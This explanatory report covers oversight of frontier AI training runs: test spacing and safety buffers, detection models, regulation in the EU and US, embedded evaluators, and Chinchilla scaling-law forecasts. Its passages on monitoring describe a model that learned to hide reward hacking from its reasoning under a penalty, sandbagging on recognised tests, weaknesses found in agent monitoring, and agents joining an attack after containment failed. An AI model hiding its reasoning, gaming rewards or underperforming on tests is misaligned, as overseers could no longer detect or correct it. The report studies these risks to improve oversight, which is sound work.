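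The weak point of this arrangement is the first filter, because if the automated tests wrongly find nothing, nobody runs the better ones. The institute said it did not know how well results from one tier serve as a proxy for those from a higher one, and it advised against making strong claims from automated testing alone. Similarly, under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, some automated tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. For that, the company wants further evidence, such as probing by human experts.

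The institute also wanted to settle in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. This matters even more during a training run than at release, because the managers who read the results have an expensive run under way and a strong incentive to judge the evidence ambiguous. OpenAI's 2025 framework has an unusually blunt rule of this type. If a model reaches the Critical level in any tracked category, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

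Outsiders can't easily tell how far the institute has progressed with testing at intervals. Most of its published work on unreleased models concerns the last days before launch, and even then it has had little time. The institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic's earlier practice of sharing systems from several stages of development came closer to the 2024 proposal, but it was voluntary.

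### Setting the alarm low enough

A model that passes its tests at one checkpoint will be more capable by the next round of tests, and more capable still after post-training. The developer therefore has to set the score that triggers action below the score it considers dangerous, leaving a gap called the safety buffer.

Some invented numbers show how to work it out. The developer tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, expects later post-training to be worth another fivefold rise, and has seen scores on a hacking benchmark go up 5 points with each doubling. A fourfold rise is 2 doublings. A fivefold rise is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 doublings. So

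buffer = 5 × (log₂ 4 + log₂ 5) = 5 × 4.32 ≈ 21.6 points.

If the danger threshold is 70 points, the alarm should be set at 48.4. A checkpoint that scores 48 would then just pass. By the next test, the model might have used four times the compute and score 58. If post-training then added 11.6 points, the finished model would score 69.6, just below the danger threshold. An alarm set at 60 would not have been triggered at either test.

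Real buffers need to be wider to allow for chance error in the score and for the time testing takes. A 200-question benchmark has a standard error of about 3.5 points near the middle of its range, so a cautious developer might lower the alarm by another 7 points. In the 100-day run above, a four-week test that starts on day 40 ends on day 68. If training continues during the test, the model's total compute grows 1.7-fold, which adds 3.8 points to its score. The two allowances lower the alarm to about 37.5. The developer can avoid the second by pausing training during the test.

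A wide buffer causes false alarms. Even without the extra allowances, this alarm goes off at one twentieth of the effective compute at which the raw model would reach the danger line (a factor of four for the gap between tests, times five for post-training). Some models that trip it will never become dangerous, and a company that hears the alarm on every run may stop taking it seriously. Testing more often, at every doubling, would help a little by cutting the buffer from 21.6 to 16.6 points. Testing checkpoints that have already had some post-training would also cut the buffer, and make it depend less on a guess about how much the remaining post-training will add. If post-training turned out to be worth a twentyfold increase in effective compute, the buffer would have to be 31.6 points.

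This calculation assumes that scores rise by the same amount with each doubling. If an ability stays near zero and then rises sharply, the rate of 5 points per doubling doesn't apply, and no buffer based on it is safe.

### How tests miss a threshold

A tester can easily miss a dangerous capability that a model has, but is less likely to find one that it lacks. The buffer calculation leaves out this asymmetry and assumes only that a test result may be slightly too high or too low. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model built around the asymmetry.

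They put all dangers on one scale, *y*, from mild to severe. A model's true level at time *t* is *y*ₜ. Evaluators have a collection of tests for different levels, and their estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which any test succeeds in bringing out the ability. A function *r*(*y*), the test sensitivity, describes how well the tests cover each level. Tests for levels above the true one always come out negative. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *y* is then

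F(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* up to *y*ₜ.

The estimate can end up that low only if every test between *y* and the true value missed. This is less likely when the tests cover that range better.

The bias, which is the average estimate minus the true level, is never positive. The chance of noticing that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold *y*\* is 1 − F(*y*\*). At the moment of crossing, *y*ₜ equals *y*\*, so the integral has zero width and this chance is zero. Tests in this mathematical model therefore always detect a crossing late.

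Suppose the sensitivity *r* is 0.5 at every level. When the AI system is one level past the threshold, there is a 39% chance that the tests have detected the crossing. The chance rises to 63% at two levels past and 86% at four. On average, the estimate is two levels too low. Doubling the sensitivity to 1 halves that error. If the evaluators have no tests for the two levels just above the threshold, they can't detect the crossing until the system has passed both levels.

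Evaluators can again compensate by setting the alarm at a lower level. With a sensitivity of 0.5, they must set it six steps below the danger level to have a 95% chance of a warning by the time a system reaches that level. This margin is in addition to the one for growth between tests.

Bova and colleagues ran simulations and found that detection gets worse with uncertainty about how AI capabilities will develop and with competition between developers. Competition can leave testing short of resources or stop the people in charge from acting on sound results. They advise dividing the effort between tests close to the current estimated frontier and tests for much more severe dangers. A programme that tests only one step ahead will track ordinary progress well but miss a sudden large advance in capabilities.

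The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured *r* for a real set of tests. It also doesn't allow for overestimates, such as METR's 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which counted cheating as success. Because the model measures delay in units of AI progress, a constant delay in those units takes less and less calendar time when progress speeds up.

### Watching the run as well as the checkpoint

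Most of a training run takes place between checkpoints. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks, and each attempt leaves a record of the model's actions, its grade and often its written reasoning. People or other AI models can search these records for cheating and attempts to get around restrictions. The written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, is especially useful because models sometimes write explicitly that they are about to take a shortcut.

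Google has described how training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. In a small run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning a good grade in a way the designers did not intend) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61% over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures suggest that such unmentioned hacks became roughly four times as common.

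A comparison supports Google's explanation. In a similar run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. So the model probably stopped mentioning hacking because of the penalty on its reasoning, not because of some general effect of longer training. This was one small run, and the size of the effect may well be different in a frontier model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

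An overseer who read only the model's reasoning would have seen the problem appear to shrink by more than half while it was actually growing. It therefore helps to track the same behaviour in at least two ways, in this case by checking the model's solutions as well as its reasoning, and to closely examine any run in which the two disagree. OpenAI now tests models for "monitorability", meaning how easily an overseer can detect bad behaviour, both during training and before release.

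Sometimes the right test does not exist yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew because the benchmark for this came out after the model did. Developers therefore have good reason to keep old checkpoints, under tight security, so that later researchers can run new tests on them and find out when in training a trait appeared.

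### OpenAI's reviews between stages

Since its July break-in, OpenAI has tightened its requirements for training, testing and release. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. According to 日本時事新聞, each review examines the safeguards as well as the model. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or decide not to release the model.

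Before staff can use a model outside the sealed research environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitorability. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of real work from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and measure how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. OpenAI also turns on the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. Staff who use the model in Codex must normally turn on Auto-Review, a tool that picks out risky actions and refers them back to the user.

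Before release, the company runs further alignment and safety tests, including automated attacks on the safeguards, and outsiders test the most capable models. Reviewers also go back over the alerts that monitoring raised during staff use, to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. This last check seems well worth copying because it takes little effort and draws on weeks of ordinary work for evidence that benchmarks can't provide.

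The reviews are still internal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may look over the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises. The reviews cover only the moves between stages. During the long research stage, OpenAI still relies mainly on containment and monitoring.

### When the model recognises a test

Every method so far depends on the model doing its best, or behaving as it normally would. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines *sandbagging* as a model's tendency to respond to a test in a way that differs significantly from how it performs under real conditions. The AI Security Institute listed this as a future concern in 2024. Google's 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a separate heading for test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a three-level scale for loss of control,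 which places a model that underperforms when told to at the lowest level and one that reliably evades many kinds of evaluation at the second.

Comparing checkpoints can help testers detect a model that underperforms on purpose. An early pretraining checkpoint is less likely to do this because it has had little chance to learn what graders want. The risk grows later in reinforcement learning, after the model has had a lot of practice at being graded. If a dangerous ability shows up clearly in one checkpoint and is missing from the next, the tester should suspect concealment before concluding that the model forgot it. A large jump in score after very little fine-tuning is also suspicious, because the model probably had the ability already.

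Realistic tests also help, which is one advantage of replaying actual work from Codex. But realistic tests of dangerous acts are hard to build, and giving agents real networks to attack can cause accidents.

Where doubt remains, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets testers either find a way to elicit the ability despite the sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound based on results where the model did not sandbag. For example, if a model scores 35 on most attempts but 60 on a version of the test that it apparently did not recognise, the developer should plan for at least 60. The second option works only if the model failed to recognise at least one of the tests.

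## What governments can require before release

Developers have so far set their own test intervals, alarms and reviews, and they can loosen them, as the vaguer frameworks of 2026 show. A law could hold them to a schedule. But most AI law follows the pattern of product safety law, in which a company's duties begin when it puts a product on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the gaps it finds in American and European rules to this pattern. It contrasts the pattern with the regulation of nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and of medicine, where a drug company must send regulators its trial plans before testing starts.

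EU rules apply from an earlier point in training than US rules do. US law mostly covers release, though it requires some reporting on internal use. Neither EU nor US officials have an explicit power to halt a training run, although two US proposals would create one.

### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know before training ends that a model will qualify because they reserve computers long in advance. A run that uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a steady pace over 100 days would reach the threshold after two days, but the developer would know the total when it set the budget, so the notice may fall due before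 the run begins.

The Commission learns from the notice that a large model is coming, but not what the model will be able to do. The Act also requires the developer to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but it sets no timetable for the tests.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories must write a safety framework and finalize it within four weeks of notifying the Commission. In the framework they name "trigger points", such as a set amount of time or compute, a new stage of development, or wider access to the model, and they run quick tests at each one. They then do a full assessment before putting the model on the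 market. The Code turns what developers promised voluntarily in 2023 into a commitment to a regulator, but each company still decides how far apart to space the tests.

Under the Code, a signatory also sorts risks into tiers of severity and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. None of the American laws requires such a forecast. Even wrong estimates could be useful, because the Commission can compare them with what the company later builds and learn how much to trust the next ones.

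The Act's coverage of models that stay inside the company is less clear. Kwon and Casper think it probably covers them, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and its exemption for science covers only systems made and used solely for research. But another clause exempts research, testing and development before a launch, which seems to include a training run. That exemption fits poorly with a duty to give notice in advance, and a company that wanted to resist early scrutiny would probably rely on it.

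The Commission also learns less about internal models. A signatory must send it a detailed report on a model when the model goes on the market. Before that, the main document is the safety framework, which describes procedures rather than any one model's results. The signatory must reassess a model whose abilities change materially, but it decides what counts as material. It must report serious incidents throughout the model's life, both before and after release.

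Under the Act, the Commission can enforce the rules for these models from August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is on the market. These powers do not include stopping a training run. Signatories of the Code promise to continue development only if the risk is acceptable, but they judge that themselves.

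### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times the European threshold. The law doesn't require a company to tell anyone when it starts such a run. California also has no register of these companies, as Kwon and Casper point out, so the state may not know which ones the law covers.

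The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model "extensively" in-house, but the law doesn't define "extensively".

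New models are sometimes only ten weeks apart, so a company could start using a model internally just after one quarterly summary and replace it before the next. Officials receive a summary of the company's conclusions without the test data, and nobody independent checks it. SB 53 also protects some employees who report wrongdoing. That protection may matter more than the summaries, because an employee who knows a summary is false can report it.

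New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. It allows only 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register, but it does not protect whistleblowers. Registration identifies the companies but not the models they have in-house. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going beyond the California and New York laws with regular public risk reports and at least one independent reviewer for every frontier developer.

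California and New York can fine a company that breaks these rules, but they cannot order it to stop training a model or hold back a release.

### A federal rule that covered training

The United States once required companies to tell the federal government about large training runs before they began. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered any planned or ongoing run above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report how they protected the weights and how the model performed in tests for dangerous capabilities. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry.

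In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports that would include training runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on January 20, 2025, before the department finalized the rule, and no federal rule has replaced it. The order would have given security agencies early notice of a run, though it did not allow the government to stop one.

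### Washington in 2026

The federal government now relies on voluntary arrangements. Its testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), has agreements with developers but gets access to a model only when the company chooses to provide it.

CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, but its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This raised concerns about its independence. Politicians could press a tester who answers to them to go easy on a company that supports them or hard on one that criticises them, and outsiders who see only the verdict could not tell whether this had happened. The White House has good reason to want news of a dangerous model quickly, which justifies a fast reporting line but not an informal one. The centre could ease the concerns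 by publishing its criteria and as much of its findings as security allows.

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a classified benchmark for hacking ability. A model whose score passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

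This is earlier than a test before public release, but it can still come after internal use has begun. Claude Mythos Preview was announced at least six weeks after internal use began. If the first partners had received it that day, a 30-day window before then would have opened at least 12 days after Anthropic's staff could use the model. The order's benchmark could in principle detect a dangerous ability in a checkpoint, but the access period is counted back from the release date, and a model that the company never intends to release has no such date.

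The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for making the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside has the access and expertise to notice. A public test of offensive hacking would help attackers and let developers train their models on the questions, so the federation accepts a classified test but wants another group to check it. Federally funded research centres, such as those at MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would do the assessing, and the agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The federation admits that the extra step would take time. It also wants published criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order lacks.

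Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, after the auditors' contracts start. Auditors of internal controls could examine training as well as release, but whether they do will depend largely on those standards.

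| Rule | Earliest point of contact | Who learns of it | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer knows a run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Can restrict or recall models on the market |
| California SB 53 | Published framework; quarterly summary of internal use | State emergency office; public in part | Fines only |
| New York RAISE Act | As California, plus registration | State officials; public in part | Fines only |
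| 2023 federal order (revoked) | Developer plans a run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Federal government | None |
| CAISSI agreements | Company hands over a model | CAISSI | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before first release to partners | Security agencies | None |
| White House Accord | Company hires an auditor | The auditor | None |

Soon after the June order, Amodei said it should have made testing mandatory. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as the risks the tests would cover.

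### Bills in Congress

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026 with four colleagues. The bill would let the government stop a training run. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the bill's requirements by company size. Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue would also need a public safety framework, a yearly audit and an entry in a federal register. They would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use.

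The largest companies, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The organization could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could go to court afterwards. The company could be fined $10 million per violation per day for breaking an order, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

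This power is strong, but it applies only in narrow circumstances. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model's escape from its developer's control. "Imminent" means present or impending. A checkpoint that can already do great damage might qualify. An order against a training run that had barely begun would be much harder to justify, because the only evidence would be a forecast, which the Secretary would have to defend before a judge.

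It is also unclear whether the bill covers early training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount of compute. In the 100-day run above, no such model exists until day 20. The definition of a developer includes companies that have only started training, so the sponsors probably meant to cover unfinished models, but a company could contest an order by arguing that it doesn't have a frontier model yet. Giving a model to a third party mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a company could share a checkpoint for outside testing without triggering the duties that come with a release.

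The FRONTIER Act counts stolen model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents. But its list of topics for a developer's framework does not include containing AI agents during training and tests. Such containment failed at OpenAI in the month the sponsors introduced the bill. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add containment language after the break-in at Hugging Face and pressed for a committee session in September to amend the bill.

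The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects, and its summary names those of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Developers would follow one set of rules instead of several. Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. If the federal regulator turned out to be weak, the bill would leave nobody else able to require these reports.

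An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make testing compulsory. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. The Department of Energy would test the most powerful models before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials could ask for code, training data and weights. But Kwon and Casper found that the bill could be enforced only when a company releases a model, so a company that kept a dangerous model in-house would face no penalty. This is odd because officials would have to look for scheming and loss of control, both of which can happen before release.

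OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June 2026. It would require the government's testing centre to evaluate models before release, but the centre could not block a release, and developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the requirement's strength would then depend on the centre's staffing. But without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up every launch without finding anything wrong. A fairer arrangement might let the centre extend the deadline if it could show a worrying result.

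The institute also doubts that terms such as "critical safety incident" will be easy to enforce. It notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count. The FRONTIER Act defines the term, but phrases like "loss of control" are still open to dispute.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's September record of the FRONTIER Act, *US HB9925* (2026), shows no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill that week, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

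### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work at a developer's offices could examine training without waiting for Congress to act. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment. The evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work, which can include unreleased models, training environments, logs, incident reports and interviews with staff.

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Testing the finished model through an ordinary connection could hardly have found them, because they were in the company's monitoring, not the model. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI that summer was the second assessment of this kind. Its investigators could not send questions to the model involved or look directly at infrastructure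 data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments that cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of models throughout their lifecycle. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A developer that refused a request for information would have to explain why. It could remove sensitive passages from a report but not unfavourable ones, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions.

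These conditions partly answer the objection in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator can spend months at a company and learn little if the company chooses what to show. The OpenAI inquiry supports the objection, since the investigators had physical access but no access to the model. It also shows that some questions can't be answered without access, because the investigators still learned why hundreds of agents had joined an attack, which nobody could have found out by testing a released model.

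Companies worry more about leaks of trade secrets and about what an inspector might find by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues concede that the work takes up staff time and may slow other projects.

Embedded evaluators have no power to stop a training run. Under the paper's proposal, they would take a serious concern to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and to the government only if neither had dealt with it. This could take too long in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral would give licensed evaluators a faster route to someone who can act, at least at the largest companies. For now, embedded evaluators are at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them.

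### Amodei's principles

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. They would apply earlier in a model's development than any American law does. A company would have to assess the risks every time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. An assessment at the start of training would have to rely on forecasts and on earlier models.

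Government agencies, or testers they license, would run mandatory tests. The government could block internal training, internal use and commercial releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". "Unacceptable" is a lower bar than the FRONTIER Act's "imminent", so the government could act on a danger earlier, but officials would have more discretion. Given the secret benchmark and the doubts about CAISSI, it seems unwise to grant that discretion without published criteria and a right of appeal.

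Embedded evaluators would become mandatory for all frontier companies. The other two principles concern speed. One would prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement, possibly through a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The other would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps on its own. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to make the weights more secure and improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. He considers six weeks a long delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports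 that Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can work on improving later ones. That wait is at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei suggests for the law.

The delay shows that a company can make a safety decision before a training run starts, when waiting doesn't waste computation already done. But Anthropic is the public's only source for the reasons behind the delay, and no outside body set the security standard that must be met before training begins. The proposed law would require the company to show its risk assessment to someone outside the company.

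Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic would also bear the cost of these rules, and thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act would spare small companies. The charge is stronger against the speed limits, because if everyone must slow down, the leading companies, including Anthropic, are more likely to stay ahead. Legislators could meet part of this objection by tying any limit to what a model can do, so that a company catching up could move faster than one at the front.

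Amodei mainly replies that voluntary restraint isn't enough, because a single company that ignores it can put the public at risk. To address the fear that China would catch up, he wants to combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, a block on Chinese access to foreign data centres and better protection against theft. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic, although Axios notes that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's broader call for a slowdown in September.

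Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by January 3, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trump still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed, and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override a veto was possible but unlikely.

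## Predicting training loss from smaller runs

Amodei's proposed assessments would require forecasts of planned models. The best-established method is to use the losses of much smaller models that the developer has already trained to predict the loss the planned model will reach. These predictions can be accurate even when the planned model uses vastly more compute, as long as the developer builds it the same way as the smaller ones. Predicting the model's capabilities from that loss is a separate and harder problem.

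### From small runs to a forecast

The developer first chooses a recipe, which covers the network design, the mix of training text, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the training settings. It then trains a series of small models that vary in number of parameters and amount of training text, and records the final loss of each. It fits a curve to these results and extends it to predict the loss of the planned run. A careful forecaster also fits a curve without the largest of the small models and checks whether it predicts their losses.

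Extending the curve makes sense because loss roughly follows a *power law*, in which multiplying compute by a given factor always shrinks loss by the same proportion. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In their simplest formula, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%.

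They also advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed this advice, and several of the largest models of the next two years had hundreds of billions of parameters but were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that these models were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The researchers, at Google's DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that a developer should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many of each.

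Part of the disagreement came from how the two teams measured loss. Kaplan's team used one learning-rate schedule for every model and estimated the losses of shorter runs from partway through longer ones. Loss usually drops late in a schedule, so these estimates were too high. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the length of each schedule to the amount of training text. They also used larger models, mostly above 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

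DeepMind then tested its own advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. That compute was nearly 200 times the largest fixed compute budget in the trials. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of a standard collection and scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%. The researchers noted that some of the lower loss may come from test passages that appeared in the training data, which is more likely for Chinchilla because it was trained on four times as much text. But this would not easily explain the broad improvement on other tasks.

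### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their trial runs in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

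The researchers found the five constants by searching for the values that brought the formula's predictions closest to the observed losses. They used an error measure that gives less weight to outliers, so that a few bad runs would not distort the curve. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the size penalty by about 21%, and doubling the text cuts the data penalty by about 18%.

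For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10¹⁰ and D is 1.4 × 10¹², which gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
= 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

A loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, equivalent on average to choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The same formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99. Its size penalty is smaller, at 0.052, but its data penalty is much larger, at 0.251.

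Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that the published constants were wrong. They worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and did not have DeepMind's data. They recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. When they fitted the formula to these points, they got

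L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

They traced the difference to two mistakes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best values. The program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them, which made further improvements too small to keep it running. A lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed the second mistake.

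The re-fit barely changes the predicted loss for Chinchilla, but it changes the components of that loss and the predictions for larger models. The last row of the table is for a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training text, which would take 100 times the compute.

| | Published constants (2022) | Re-fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
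| Size penalty for Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty for Chinchilla | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss at 100 times the compute | 1.81 | 1.89 |

Two curves that agree closely near the data can still give different estimates of how much further loss can fall. The two forecasts are about 0.04 apart for Chinchilla and 0.07 apart for the larger model. The extra compute lowers loss by 0.12 with the published constants but by only 0.09 with the re-fit, because less of Chinchilla's loss is avoidable under the re-fit.

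The constants also determine how to divide a compute budget between parameters and text. Since compute is about 6ND, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, the point where a small shift between parameters and text makes no difference. For Chinchilla, the re-fit makes the two sides 0.0283 and 0.0275, so DeepMind's choice of 20 tokens per parameter was almost exactly right. The published constants make them 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that Chinchilla needed fewer parameters and more text, with the best ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter. That contradicts both the model DeepMind built and its two other methods of estimating the best ratio.

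*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of text to parameters is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is compute. With the published constants, the ratio rises by a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute. With the re-fit, in which α and β are almost equal, it falls by about 6%. The re-fit therefore supports the simple advice to increase text and parameters equally better than the published constants did.

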